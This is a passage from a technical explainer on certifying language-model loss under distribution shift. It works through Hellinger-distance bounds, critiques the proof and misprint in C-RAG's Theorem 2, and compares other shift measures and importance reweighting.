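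1 − ρ² ≤ √(ee′) + √((1 − e)(1 − e′)).

Now write e as sin²φ and e′ as sin²ψ, with both angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The right-hand side becomes sin φ sin ψ + cos φ cos ψ, which equals cos(ψ − φ), and the left-hand side is cos θ. So ψ can exceed φ by at most θ, and the worst error rate under Q is

sin²(φ + θ),

or 1 if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees.

For an error rate of 0.30, φ is 33.2 degrees. At ρ = 0.1 the sum of the angles is 41.3 degrees and the worst error rate is 0.436. At ρ = 0.2 the sum is 49.5 degrees and the worst error rate is 0.578. Subtracting θ instead of adding it gives the best case, which is 0.180 at ρ = 0.1, so even this small radius allows a wide range of error rates.

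Some Q within the radius produces the worst case, so no formula that uses only e and ρ can give a smaller bound. At ρ = 0.1, that Q makes every example the model gets wrong 1.45 times as common and every example it gets right 0.81 times as common. Ordinary users are unlikely to shift their questions so precisely towards the model's mistakes, because they don't know where those are. Someone who knew the model's weak points and wanted it to fail could come closer to the worst case.

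An operator who knows only ρ can also convert it to a total variation distance and add sin θ to the expected loss. The table compares the result with the exact worst case.

| Error rate under P | Worst case, ρ = 0.1 | Via total variation, ρ = 0.1 | Worst case, ρ = 0.2 | Via total variation, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.290 |
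| 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.191 | 0.238 | 0.330 |
| 0.30 | 0.436 | 0.441 | 0.578 | 0.580 |

This pattern follows from a trigonometric identity, by which the rise in the error rate, sin²(φ + θ) − sin²φ, equals sin θ × sin(2φ + θ). Using total variation replaces the factor sin(2φ + θ) with 1. For ρ = 0.2, this barely changes the bound at an error rate of 0.30, but at 0.01 it doubles the bound to 0.29. A shift that raised the error rate from 0.01 to 0.29 would have a Hellinger distance of at least 0.33, which exceeds the limit of 0.2.

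The comparison favours the Hellinger distance because it starts from a Hellinger radius. If the operator knows directly that the total variation distance is at most 0.28, an error rate of 0.01 can rise to 0.29 in the worst case, and the Hellinger calculation cannot improve on that bound.

Some recent work on language models still uses total variation. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), on models that call software tools, adds the distance to the target and cautions that the result is useful only when the distance is known or tightly limited. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), on reasoning models that may decline to answer, instead adds the largest rise, over all thresholds, in the rate of wrong answers that score below the threshold. It then uses total variation as an upper limit on that rise. Both papers' guarantees hold on average over calibration sets.

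By the data-processing inequality, grouping or summarising examples in the same way under P and Q cannot increase the distance between them. This lets us reduce two whole distributions to a pair of error rates. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) makes the same reduction for prediction sets, using other measures of difference such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its theorem doesn't cover the Hellinger distance, because it requires a measure that becomes infinite as soon as Q contains anything impossible under P. A finite limit on such a measure rules out wholly new prompts, whereas a Hellinger radius of 0.1 allows up to 2% of test prompts to be wholly new.

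### Losses between 0 and 1

The formula sin²(φ + θ) also covers partial scores. We can replace each loss with a coin toss that gives 1 with probability equal to the loss and 0 otherwise, so a loss of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3. This changes neither the expected loss nor the distance between P and Q, since the coin toss follows the same rule under both. The new loss is always 0 or 1, so the argument above applies to it.

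The coin adds randomness that the original losses did not have, so the result is too pessimistic when the losses vary little. Weber and colleagues' main theorem uses the variation. Write σ for the standard deviation of the loss under P. For losses between 0 and 1,

R_Q ≤ R_P + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × σ + ρ²(2 − ρ²) × [1 − R_P − σ²/(1 − R_P)],

provided that

ρ² ≤ 1 − [1 + (1 − R_P)²/σ²]^(−1/2).

In terms of the angle, the factor multiplying σ is sin 2θ and the factor before the square bracket is sin²θ.

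Weber and colleagues prove this with a technique from quantum chemistry that uses Gram matrices, which are tables of the inner products between vectors. A shorter version needs only two vectors and an angle. Let the credit for an example be 1 minus its loss, and let γ = 1 − R_P be the average credit under P. Multiplying each entry √p(z) of P's vector by the credit for z gives a new vector, with a component of length γ along P's vector and a component of length σ at right angles to it.

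Q's direction makes an angle of at most θ with P's. Its inner product with the new vector is therefore smallest when it leans directly away from the component of length σ, and even then it is at least γ cos θ − σ sin θ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the same inner product from above, to √γ × √(1 − R_Q). Putting the two limits together and squaring gives

1 − R_Q ≥ (γ cos θ − σ sin θ)² / γ,

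and expanding the square produces the theorem. One may square the inequality only if γ cos θ − σ sin θ is not negative, and the condition on ρ ensures this.

When each answer is either right or wrong, σ is sin φ cos φ and γ is cos²φ. The right-hand side then simplifies to cos²(φ + θ), so the worst error rate is sin²(φ + θ), as before. For the same average loss, a smaller standard deviation gives a smaller upper bound.

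| Loss with an average of 0.30 under P | Bound at ρ = 0.1 | Bound at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer scores exactly 0.30 | 0.314 | 0.355 |
| Standard deviation 0.20 | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Every answer right or wrong (standard deviation 0.458) | 0.436 | 0.578 |

In the first row, the increase from 0.30 to 0.314 comes entirely from new prompts. Reweighting examples that all have a loss of 0.30 cannot change their average, but 2% of the traffic under Q can still be new prompts on which the model's loss is 1.

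For any given average and standard deviation, some loss reaches the bound exactly. With an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, that loss is 1 on 7.5% of examples and 0.243 on the rest. Under the worst Q, the share of examples with a loss of 1 rises to 16.6%, which brings the expected loss to 0.369. So an operator who knows only the average and the standard deviation cannot get a tighter bound than the theorem's, although one who used the full distribution of the losses might.

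The history assistant shows what the extra information is worth. If its losses of 0.2 on people and 0.7 on dates are the same for every question within a topic, the standard deviation happens to be 0.20. With the distance of 0.227 calculated earlier, the theorem gives

0.30 + 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.04/0.70) = 0.484.

The expected loss under the new mix is actually 0.45, and the total variation bound was 0.60.

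If the answers are instead either right or wrong, with error rates of 20% on people and 70% on dates, the standard deviation rises to 0.458 and the theorem gives a bound of 0.615, which is looser than the total variation bound. An operator who is sure that only the mix of topics has changed can average the losses within each topic before applying the theorem, which brings the bound back to 0.484. Weber and colleagues similarly note that their certificate for a given radius covers every kind of shift of that size, so it is looser than necessary when the real shift is of one particular kind.

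They designed one experiment to come close to the worst case. They coloured handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier learned to rely on the colour. They then tested it on mixtures of original digits and digits with the colours swapped. In the ideal version, the classifier is always right on the original digits and always wrong on the swapped ones, so its error rate equals the share s of swapped digits in the mixture. The bound for a classifier with an error rate of zero under P is sin²θ, which also equals s because the swapped digits never occurred under P. On the real classifier, their certificates were close to the measured losses.

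Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes in two collections, one of small photographs and one of Yelp reviews. Their bounds held for these shifts, but there was a clear gap between the bounds and the measured losses. They attribute the gap partly to random changes missing the worst case. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a smaller bound would have been enough in practice.

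### From the theorem to a certificate for generated text

Nobody knows R_P or σ exactly. C-RAG's Theorem 2, which gives a guarantee for generated text under a distribution shift, therefore replaces both with limits that Kang and colleagues compute from the calibration set. The running example, with n = 1,000, an average loss of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.20, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, illustrates each step of their proof. If this average and standard deviation were exactly R_P and σ, Weber and colleagues' theorem would give an upper bound of 0.369 on the expected loss after the shift.

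The proof begins by dropping the term σ²/(1 − R_P), which leaves

R_Q ≤ R_P + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × σ + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R_P).

Since that term only lowers the bound, the inequality remains true without it. Dropping it raises the bound in the running example from 0.369 to 0.370. Kang and colleagues point out that the shorter expression increases with both the mean and the variance, so one can substitute upper limits for them. The full expression also increases with both wherever its condition holds, so they could have kept the term, though the formula would have been less tidy.

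Next comes the mean. Hoeffding's inequality, with a failure probability of δ/4, gives

R_P ≤ 0.30 + √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) ) = 0.30 + 0.043 = 0.343.

For the standard deviation, the proof uses an inequality that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, again with a failure probability of δ/4:

σ ≤ 0.20 + √( 2 ln(4/δ) / (n − 1) ) = 0.20 + 0.086 = 0.286.

The margin for the standard deviation is twice as wide as the margin for the mean, but it affects the result less because the formula multiplies σ by only 0.279 at this radius.

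The probability that either limit fails is at most δ/2. With 95% confidence, then,

R_Q ≤ 0.343 + 0.279 × 0.286 + 0.0199 × 0.657 = 0.436.

This equals the worst case for right-or-wrong answers with a known error rate of 0.30, but only by coincidence. The whole increase in that case came from the shift, whereas here about 0.070 comes from the shift and 0.066 from sampling error.

The proof could have ended here, at its equation 100. This inequality limits the expected loss under the test distribution, which is what the operator wants to know, and holds with more than the requested 90% confidence.

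### Sampling error added twice

Kang and colleagues take two more steps. They introduce a quantity R̂_ρ, which represents the average loss on n hypothetical examples from Q. By Hoeffding's inequality, such an average would exceed R_Q by at most √(ln(8/δ)/(2n)), or 0.047, with probability at least 1 − δ/4. Adding this to 0.436 gives a limit of R̄ = 0.483 on the hypothetical average.

They then treat R̄ as if it were an average measured on a calibration set and apply the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound to it, with δ/8 in place of δ. The result is the published bound, α̂(ρ), which is about 0.525 in the running example. The proof thus converts a bound on the expected loss under Q into a larger bound on a sample average under Q, then converts that into a still larger bound on the expected loss under Q. Each conversion adds a margin for sampling error, although the proof had already accounted for the sampling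 error in the only sample there is.

| Stage of the proof | Bound on expected loss under Q |
|---|---|
| Theorem of Weber and colleagues, mean and standard deviation known exactly | 0.369 |
| Variance term dropped | 0.370 |
| Mean and standard deviation limited using 1,000 scores | 0.436 |
| Margin for an imaginary sample from Q | 0.483 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound applied to the result (the published formula) | 0.525 |

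The published number is still a valid upper bound, because it is larger than 0.436, but two much simpler methods give tighter bounds without measuring the spread. Both start from the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound on the expected loss under P, which was 0.327 at 90% confidence. A Hellinger distance of at most 0.1 implies a total variation distance of at most 0.141, and adding this to 0.327 gives 0.468. Putting 0.327 into the formula sin²(φ + θ) instead gives 0.465. So with 1,000 examples, measuring the standard deviation, which should give the more elaborate method its advantage, does not make up for the repeated margins.

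Using the standard deviation once, directly, tightens the bound. If the operator gives δ/2 to each of the two limits and keeps the variance term, the bound is 0.427 at 90% confidence, almost a fifth lower than the published 0.525. This requires no new data or assumptions.

The difference is larger for right-or-wrong answers. An average of 0.30 then has a standard deviation of about 0.458, and the published formula gives a bound of about 0.60. The exact binomial calculation limits the error rate under P to 0.319, and applying sin²(φ + θ) to that limit gives a bound of 0.456.

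All the sampling margins shrink as the calibration set grows. With 10,000 examples and a standard deviation of 0.20, the more elaborate published formula gives a bound of about 0.418, which is tighter than the 0.449 from the total variation method. As the number of examples increases further, the published bound approaches 0.370, while the total variation bound cannot go below 0.441.

### What the guarantee covers

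As printed, Theorem 2 bounds the loss on a single test example from Q by α̂(ρ) with probability at least 1 − δ, but its proof bounds the expected loss. C-RAG's guarantee without a shift has the same mistake. For right-or-wrong answers with an error rate of 0.30 under P, the published bound at a radius of 0.1 is about 0.60, but under the worst Q, 43.6% of the outputs have a loss of 1, which is above that bound.

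A guarantee for single outputs is possible, but it needs a different calculation. If an output counts as a failure when its loss is above a chosen threshold t, the problem is again one of error rates. To keep the failure rate at or below 10% under every Q within a radius of 0.1, the rate under P must be no more than sin²(18.4° − 8.1°), or 3.2%. The operator would have to set t at the 96.8th percentile of losses under P instead of the 90th. At a radius of 0.2, t would have to be at the 99.86th percentile.

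Cauchois and colleagues prove that, for the measures they allow, the worst-case percentile is always an ordinary percentile at a stricter level. That level depends on the radius and the measure but not on the distribution of scores. They also work out the correction for a finite calibration set. For right-or-wrong answers with an error rate of 0.30, the threshold is 1, so the guarantee for single outputs contains no information.

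### The condition on the radius

The other slip in the statement is in the restriction on ρ. Apart from allowances for sampling error, Theorem 2 requires ρ² to be at most

1 − [1 + (1 − R_P)²/σ²]^(−2),

where the theorem of Weber and colleagues has an exponent of −1/2. Kang and colleagues quote that theorem with the correct exponent in their appendix, and again in the proof, so the −2 appears to be a copying error.

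The angles show that −1/2 is the right exponent. With right-or-wrong answers, the expression in square brackets equals 1/e, where e is the error rate. An exponent of −1/2 therefore gives the condition 1 − ρ² ≥ √e, which is cos θ ≥ sin φ, or φ + θ ≤ 90°. The error rate under Q can reach 1 when φ + θ = 90°, which for e = 0.30 happens at a radius of 0.67.

With an exponent of −2, the condition becomes 1 − ρ² ≥ e² and allows a radius of up to 0.95. At that radius, θ is 84.8 degrees and φ + θ is 118 degrees. Because the sine falls again after 90 degrees, sin²(φ + θ) is only 0.78, even though some distributions well inside that radius make the model wrong every time. Anyone using the full formula of Weber and colleagues with the misprinted condition could therefore issue a false certificate.

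The misprint does no harm in C-RAG because the proof drops the variance term at the start. Without that term, the bound is above 1 whenever the correct condition fails. In that case γ cos θ is less than σ sin θ, so 1 minus the shortened bound, which equals γ cos²θ − 2σ sin θ cos θ, is negative. At the radius of 0.95, the shortened formula gives 1.08 before any allowance for sampling error. An operator can therefore ignore the condition and treat any result above 1 as uninformative.

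The finite-sample formula that Weber and colleagues print has an error that would matter more to someone copying it. It omits the basic Hoeffding margin for the mean, which is 0.036 at 99% confidence for the 2,000 Yelp reviews in their experiments. When ρ is 0, the formula reduces to the average loss on the calibration set, which falls below the expected loss about half the time, rather than at most 1% of the time as 99% confidence requires. Their appendix contains what is needed for the correct formula, and C-RAG's proof includes the missing margin.

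## How large a shift does the guarantee tolerate, and where does the figure come from?

A certificate for a radius of ρ = 0.1 is useful only to someone who can judge whether the new traffic lies within that radius. That judgement requires evidence other than the calibration scores, and a helpful first step is to translate ρ into changes that might appear in a log of prompts.

### What fits inside a radius

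When a share s of the traffic consists of wholly new prompts and the rest still follows P, Σ√(pq) is √(1 − s), as before, so

ρ² = 1 − √(1 − s).

Weber and colleagues use this formula to calculate the distance for their mixtures of original and recoloured digits.

An operator who knows that the shift has this form can use the bound (1 − s)R_P + s, which is much smaller than the worst case over the whole radius. The calculation is the same as for the 5% of unknown traffic earlier. The table compares this bound with the worst case, sin²(φ + θ), for the running example, where the certified limit on R_P is 0.327.

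| Share of wholly new prompts | ρ | Bound if the rest is unchanged | Worst case over the whole radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.334 | 0.424 |
| 2% | 0.100 | 0.340 | 0.465 |
| 5% | 0.159 | 0.361 | 0.549 |
| 8% | 0.202 | 0.381 | 0.609 |
| 20% | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.771 |

With 2% new prompts, the shift adds 0.013 to the bound if the operator knows its form and 0.138 otherwise. The second figure is larger because a Hellinger radius of 0.1 also covers distributions in which every question the model gets wrong becomes more common. An operator who knows only that at most 2% of the traffic will be replaced should state the limit as a total variation distance, which gives 0.347, because converting it to a Hellinger radius loses most of that information.

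The same formula applies when old traffic disappears. If a customer who sent 10% of the prompts leaves, the distance is 0.23, which is outside a radius of 0.2. The average loss on the remaining prompts is at most R_P/(1 − s), which is 0.363 here, while the worst case over all shifts at that distance is 0.643.

Changes in topic mix use up the radius more slowly. At ρ = 0.1, a topic can grow from 1% of the traffic to 5.7%, from 20% to 32%, or from 50% to 64%. For the history assistant, with losses of 0.2 on people and 0.7 on dates, a rise in date questions from 20% to 32% raises the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.362. The general bound from the mean and standard deviation was 0.369, so knowing that only the topic mix had changed would tighten the operator's bound very little.

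An observed change in a failure rate sets a minimum for ρ, since no smaller shift could have produced it. Cauchois and colleagues calibrated sets of candidate labels on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on new versions that other researchers had built by carefully following the original procedures. The sets should have missed the correct label 5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet, but they missed it about 12% and 20% of the time. Those changes require Hellinger distances of at least 0.09 and 0.10, so even a careful attempt to collect the same data again can produce a shift as large as a radius of 0.1 allows.

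### How C-RAG tested its bound

Kang and colleagues tested the bound for shifted data on four writing tasks: subject lines for work emails (the AESLC dataset), sentences built from given concepts (CommonGen), and descriptions of data records (DART) and of restaurants (E2E). They again used Llama-2-7b, now with 15 retrieved examples per prompt, and kept the same loss and δ.

They repeated the test with four retrievers. One, BM25, matches words. The others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two of these were general-purpose models, from OpenAI and the Beijing laboratory BAAI, and the third had been trained on examples from the same tasks. The bounds were above the measured losses for all four. Up to ρ = 0.2, the bounds rose roughly linearly with ρ and stayed below 1, so they were still informative.

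To create a shift, their procedure draws a test set of n examples at random from a pool and gives each one a random weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The shifted loss is the weighted average. The procedure computes the distance between these weights and equal ones as

√( 1 − Σ √(wᵢ/n) ).

Randomly reweighting the test examples is a weak test of the guarantee, because the weights are unrelated to the losses. Some badly answered prompts count for more and others for less, and the effects nearly cancel. For 1,000 test examples whose losses have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, random weights at a distance of 0.2 typically move the average by about 0.004, whereas the theorem allows for a rise to 0.458. With the test set's sampling error included, the weighted average has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so the ordinary bound of 0.327, which makes no allowance for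 shift, would have held in nearly every trial.

With a larger test set, the weighted average would approach the expected loss under P, because random weights do not change the population the examples come from. Weights chosen with knowledge of the losses would make a much harder test. If answers are scored as right or wrong, such weights could raise the average loss from 0.30 to 0.436 at a distance of only 0.1.

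Kang and colleagues do not specify how they draw the weights, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, a large test set would almost always give a distance close to 0.34. Distances below 0.2 require weights that are closer to equal.

The researchers describe the shifted bounds as valid and tight. The experiment supports validity for known, random reweightings of existing examples, but the bounds should become looser as ρ grows, because they rise while the average measured loss does not. None of the trials involved calibrating on email data and testing on restaurant data, introducing a new kind of prompt, or replacing the model. The researchers knew each distance exactly because they had chosen the weights.

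The bounds for the four retrievers rose with the same slope. As Kang and colleagues note, the ranking at ρ = 0.2 therefore mostly repeats the ranking without a shift. It gives no evidence about which retriever performs best on unfamiliar prompts.

### Why the new prompts do not reveal ρ

Once the system is running, an operator has a log of new prompts and might hope to measure ρ from it. But ρ concerns complete examples, and a log of prompts shows only part of each one. Let ρ_X be the distance between the two distributions of prompts, and suppose that for any given prompt the distance between the old and new distributions of references and outputs is h. Then

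1 − ρ² = (1 − ρ_X²)(1 − h²).

If ρ_X and h are both 0.1, ρ is 0.141. If the supplier replaces the model while users keep asking the same questions, ρ_X is 0 and the entire shift is in h.

Under pure covariate shift, h is 0, and the prompts alone would in principle be enough to estimate the Hellinger distance. But Weber and colleagues write that estimating this distance from data "remains largely an open problem". Comparing the texts directly does not work, because two logs of 1,000 prompts from the same distribution may have no prompt in common, and a naive calculation would then give the maximum distance of 1.

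The usual remedy is to summarise each prompt, for example by its topic or by the group its embedding falls into, and compare the summaries. By the data-processing inequality, the distance between the summaries can't exceed the true distance, but it can be smaller. Suppose nobody wrote in Swahili before, and 5% of users now switch to it but still ask about people and dates in the usual proportions. Comparing topics would give a distance of 0, while the true distance is at least 0.159.

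A finer summary captures more of the shift but also adds more sampling noise to the measured distance. If an operator sorts two samples of 1,000 prompts into 41 common topics, the measured distance will typically be about 0.1 even when both samples come from the same distribution. With k topics and n prompts in each sample, the average squared distance due to chance is roughly (k − 1)/(4n). The operator has to subtract this noise before treating the measurement as a minimum for ρ.

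Such a minimum can still show that a certificate does not apply. Suppose a classifier, trained on other prompts, can tell old prompts from new ones 60% of the time when the two are equally common. The total variation distance must then be at least 0.2, so ρ is at least 0.14, and a certificate for a radius of 0.1 does not apply. If the classifier does no better than chance, the operator learns only that this classifier detected no difference.

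The theorem remains true if ρ measures the distance between the two distributions of loss and ignores the rest of each example, because R_Q depends only on the distribution of losses. Measuring that distance requires scored answers from the new traffic, but anyone who has them can apply Hoeffding's formula to them directly. With 100 scored answers, the formula gives a margin of 0.107 with no assumption about the shift, which is less than the worst case adds at ρ = 0.1.

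### Borrowing a radius from past variation

Cauchois and colleagues call choosing the radius "a fundamental challenge" and propose estimating it from variation within the calibration data. They reason that future data could plausibly differ from the calibration average as much as parts of the calibration data do. They describe the approach as well motivated but heuristic.

Their procedure takes many directions in the space of inputs, such as time or a combination of features, and checks every sufficiently large slice of the data along each one. It then finds the smallest threshold that gives the desired coverage on all the slices for most directions, and computes the radius that corresponds to that threshold. In one simulation, they sampled 5,000 directions, considered slices containing at least a third of the data, and required coverage for 95% of the directions. A faster version fits a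 regression to find a single direction along which the scores get worse.

The radius this produces is much smaller than the distance to the slices. A slice containing a third of the data lies at a Hellinger distance of 0.65 from the whole, and at that radius the bound for an error rate of 0.30 would be almost 1. The model's performance on the slices determines the radius. If the error rate were 0.45 on the worst third and 0.30 on the whole, a Hellinger radius of 0.11 would be enough to cover that slice, but it would not cover every other distribution at a distance of 0.65.

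On the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, all three ways of choosing the direction gave better coverage than the standard method, without much larger sets of labels. This is encouraging because nobody built those test sets to match the kind of slice the procedure looks for. But past variation cannot provide a limit for a new model or a market the product has never served, and Cauchois and colleagues list the right level of robustness as an open question.

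Robotics researchers have the same difficulty. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study a vehicle that must avoid moving obstacles whose behaviour may change. They state that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. They suggest treating it as a tuning parameter or estimating it from some data collected in the new environment.

They also try to reduce the remaining distance. A generative model produces artificial calibration data to match a condition the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density, so the allowance for a shift only has to cover the mismatch between the artificial data and reality. In simulations with ten environments, five of which the generative model had not seen in training, the versions with this allowance met the 90% coverage target and almost entirely avoided collisions. Artificial data without the allowance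 did not always prevent collisions when the vehicle could not correct its plan along the way.

For a condition with no test data, Rahaman and colleagues pool data from the most similar conditions they have seen, so the guarantee depends on the new condition resembling those conditions. A language model operator could similarly keep a separate calibration set for each language or customer, but would still need a radius to cover differences within each group.

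### Reporting a curve

An operator who cannot justify a particular radius ρ can report the bound for every radius and let the reader choose. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the only random step is the bound on R_P, and whenever that bound is correct, the limits calculated from it are correct for all radii. A regulator can therefore pick a radius after seeing the limits without weakening the 90% confidence.

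The operator can also turn the question round and ask how large a shift the system could tolerate before its expected loss might exceed the target. If U is the certified limit on R_P, the largest allowable angle is

θ = arcsin √α − arcsin √U,

and ρ is √(1 − cos θ). For U = 0.327 this gives the second column below. The third shows what share of wholly new prompts would use up that radius, and the last shows what share the system could tolerate if the operator knew that nothing else had changed.

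| Target α | Largest ρ | New prompts within that radius | New prompts tolerable if the rest is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.017 | 0.06% | 3.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.054 | 0.6% | 10.8% |
| 0.45 | 0.089 | 1.6% | 18.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 3.1% | 25.7% |

With a certified limit of 0.327, a target of 0.35 leaves almost no room for an arbitrary shift. Using the measured spread of the losses allows a slightly larger shift. If their standard deviation is 0.20, the largest radius for a target of 0.40 rises from 0.054 to about 0.07.

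A curve shows how the guarantee depends on the size of the shift, but the operator still has to assume a size. Two readers who disagree about how much the traffic will change can use the curve to check whether their disagreement affects the decision. If the shift is like those in the replicated image collections, a system that tolerates only 0.02 has hardly any protection, and the operator would do better to look for a more specific assumption.

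### Choosing a different measure

Cauchois and colleagues work with f-divergences, a family of measures that average some function of the ratio q(z)/p(z). Their experiments use the χ² divergence, which in its usual form is

D = Σ [q(z) − p(z)]² / p(z),

the average squared relative change in how common each example is. It gives a simple bound on the expected loss. Since R_Q − R_P equals Σ (q − p)(L − R_P), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies

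R_Q ≤ R_P + √D × σ.

When the history assistant's mix changes to half and half, D is 0.5625 and its square root is 0.75. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the bound is 0.45, which is exactly the new expected loss. The Hellinger theorem gave a looser bound of 0.484. But D, like the other measures that Cauchois and colleagues allow, becomes infinite if any prompts are entirely new.

| Shift | Hellinger | Total variation | χ² |
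|---|---|---|---|
| Date questions rise from 20% to 50% | 0.227 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 2% of prompts are wholly new | 0.100 | 0.02 | infinite |
| 2% of the old traffic disappears | 0.100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

To use χ², the operator has to know how much the frequencies of existing prompts can change and be sure that no new prompts will arrive. That may be reasonable for an internal tool with a fixed menu of requests, but it is hard to defend for a public chatbot.

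Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, separate small changes to every example from large changes to a few. In their model, each example may first move by up to a distance r, and then a share s of the examples may change to anything at all. With r = 0 this is a limit on total variation, and wholly new prompts are allowed. If moving an example by r can raise its loss by at most kr, the expected loss satisfies

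R_Q ≤ R_P + kr + s.

The constant k is the obstacle for text, for the same reason as with the Wasserstein distance, and it was a problem even for images. Aolaritei and colleagues found that a value of k valid everywhere gave very loose results, so they set it to 2 by hand. This choice was adequate in their tests with noisy pixels and wrong labels, but it provides no guarantee.

They also tried photographs from wildlife cameras, calibrating on familiar camera positions and testing on new ones. They plotted the coverage for a grid of r and s values instead of choosing the values beforehand. The combinations that just reached 90% coverage gave sets of about 7 labels out of 182. They needed labelled photographs from the new cameras to find those combinations, and they leave automatic estimation of r and s to future work.

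For a language model it would be easier to apply the two limits to the loss directly. The operator would assume that rewording raises the loss by at most 0.02 on all but 2% of prompts, which adds 0.04 to the bound. Rewording the calibration prompts and scoring the new answers would give some evidence for this assumption, but only for the kinds of rewording the operator had thought of.

A measure of shift can also count only the changes that cause failures. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, for example, measures the rise in submitted wrong answers and adds it to its target.

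The advantage is clear in one of the paper's experiments, which applied a cut-off for submitting answers from DAPO, a collection of mathematics problems, to Omni-MATH, a harder collection. The model was Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per problem, and the target for wrong submissions was 6.5%. The DAPO cut-off let every valid answer through.

| Outcome | DAPO | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
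| Correct answer submitted | 47.9% | 25.3% |
| Wrong answer submitted | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| No answer | 47.1% | 64.9% |

Most of the change was from correct answers to no answer, which does not count as a loss. If these measured rates were exact, the total variation distance would be at least 22.6 percentage points, and adding it to the target would give a limit of at least 29.1%. Wrong submissions rose by only 4.8 points, which gives a limit of 11.3% for this cut-off. The Hellinger distance between the two sets of outcomes is 0.17, close to the largest radius at which C-RAG's bounds were still informative, and the distance between complete examples is at least as large.

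For a finished system with right-or-wrong losses, the rise in failures is R_Q − R_P, the quantity the operator wanted to bound. Measuring it requires graded answers from the new distribution, which the operator could use more directly to set a new cut-off. Doing so with 300 graded Omni-MATH problems reduced the rate of wrong submissions from 9.8% to 3.7%.

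## Can the calibration losses be reweighted to match the new prompts?

If only the mix of prompts has changed, and the operator knows how it changed, they can weight each calibration loss by how much more or less common that kind of prompt is in the new traffic. They then don't need to plan for every shift within a radius.

### The identity behind reweighting

Multiplying and dividing by p(z) turns an average over Q into an average over P:

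R_Q = Σ q(z) L(z) = Σ p(z) × [q(z)/p(z)] × L(z) = E_P[ w L ].

The ratio w = q/p is the importance weight, and statisticians call reweighting by it a change of measure. This works as long as every example that can occur under Q can also occur under P. Under covariate shift, the probabilities of the references and outputs for a given prompt cancel, which leaves w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The weight depends on the prompt alone, so the operator can estimate it from unscored new prompts.

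The average of w × L over the calibration set is therefore an estimate of R_Q. If no weight exceeds W, each product lies between 0 and W. Dividing by W brings it back to the range that Hoeffding's inequality needs, and multiplying the result by W gives

U = (1/n) Σ w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ + W √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This holds for any loss between 0 and 1, monotone or not.

### Short and long questions

Suppose a system has an average loss of 0.1 on short questions and 0.5 on long ones. Short questions make up 90% of the calibration distribution but half of the test traffic, so the expected loss rises from 0.14 to 0.30. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a short question and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a long one. Suppose also that the 1,000 calibration questions include 900 short and 100 long ones, with average losses of exactly 0.1 and 0.5.

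Without weights, the average calibration loss is 0.14 and the simple Hoeffding bound is 0.174, far below the true expected loss of 0.30. With weights, the average is 0.30 and the margin is 5 × 0.034 = 0.17, so the bound is 0.47. An operator who knew only the Hellinger distance between the two mixes, about 0.33, would need a higher bound. For right-or-wrong answers, it would be 0.56 if the 0.14 were exact, and 0.61 after allowing for sampling error.

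The margin of 0.17 is wider than necessary because it is calculated as if every product could reach 5, when only one in ten can. The operator can instead average the losses on short and long questions separately and give each average a weight of one half. Each short question then gets 0.5/900 of the total weight and each long one 0.5/100. In a version of Hoeffding's inequality for terms with different ranges, the margin depends on the sum of the squares of these shares, which is 1/360. The margin is therefore 0.057, the same as for 360 equally weighted examples.

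The figure of 360 is the *effective sample size*. In general it is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is roughly n/(1 + D), where D is the χ² divergence from the previous section. If long questions had been only 1% of the calibration set, their weight would have been 50 and the effective sample size about 40. Scoring more of the rare kind helps a great deal. Another 100 long questions would raise the effective sample size from 360 to 655.

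Separate averages work when the weight is constant within known categories. For weights that vary from prompt to prompt, one can use the fact that e^(−y) is at most 1 − y + y²/2 for any positive y. Putting this in place of Hoeffding's lemma gives a margin of

√( 2 E_P[w²] ln(1/δ) / n ),

which is 0.113 here. It depends on the average squared weight, 2.78, so a few very large weights do less damage.

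| What the operator uses (true expected loss 0.30) | 90% bound |
|---|---|
| Hellinger distance of at most 0.325, right-or-wrong answers | 0.61 |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Weights, with the range scaled to the largest | 0.47 |
| Weights, with their average square | 0.41 |
| Separate averages, with the new mix known | 0.36 |

### Bounding the whole distribution of loss

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied weighting to generated text as part of a method for choosing the fixed instructions that precede every user's message. Developers usually pick the instructions with the lowest average loss. But an average of 0.30 could mean that every answer has a loss of 0.30, or that three in ten have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, and the second system may be unacceptable.

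Their method bounds the whole distribution of loss instead. Let V(β) be the smallest loss that at least a share β of outputs do not exceed. If V(0.9) is 0.2, nine in ten outputs have a loss of 0.2 or less. Many summaries of the losses are weighted averages of this curve,

∫ Ψ(β) V(β) dβ,

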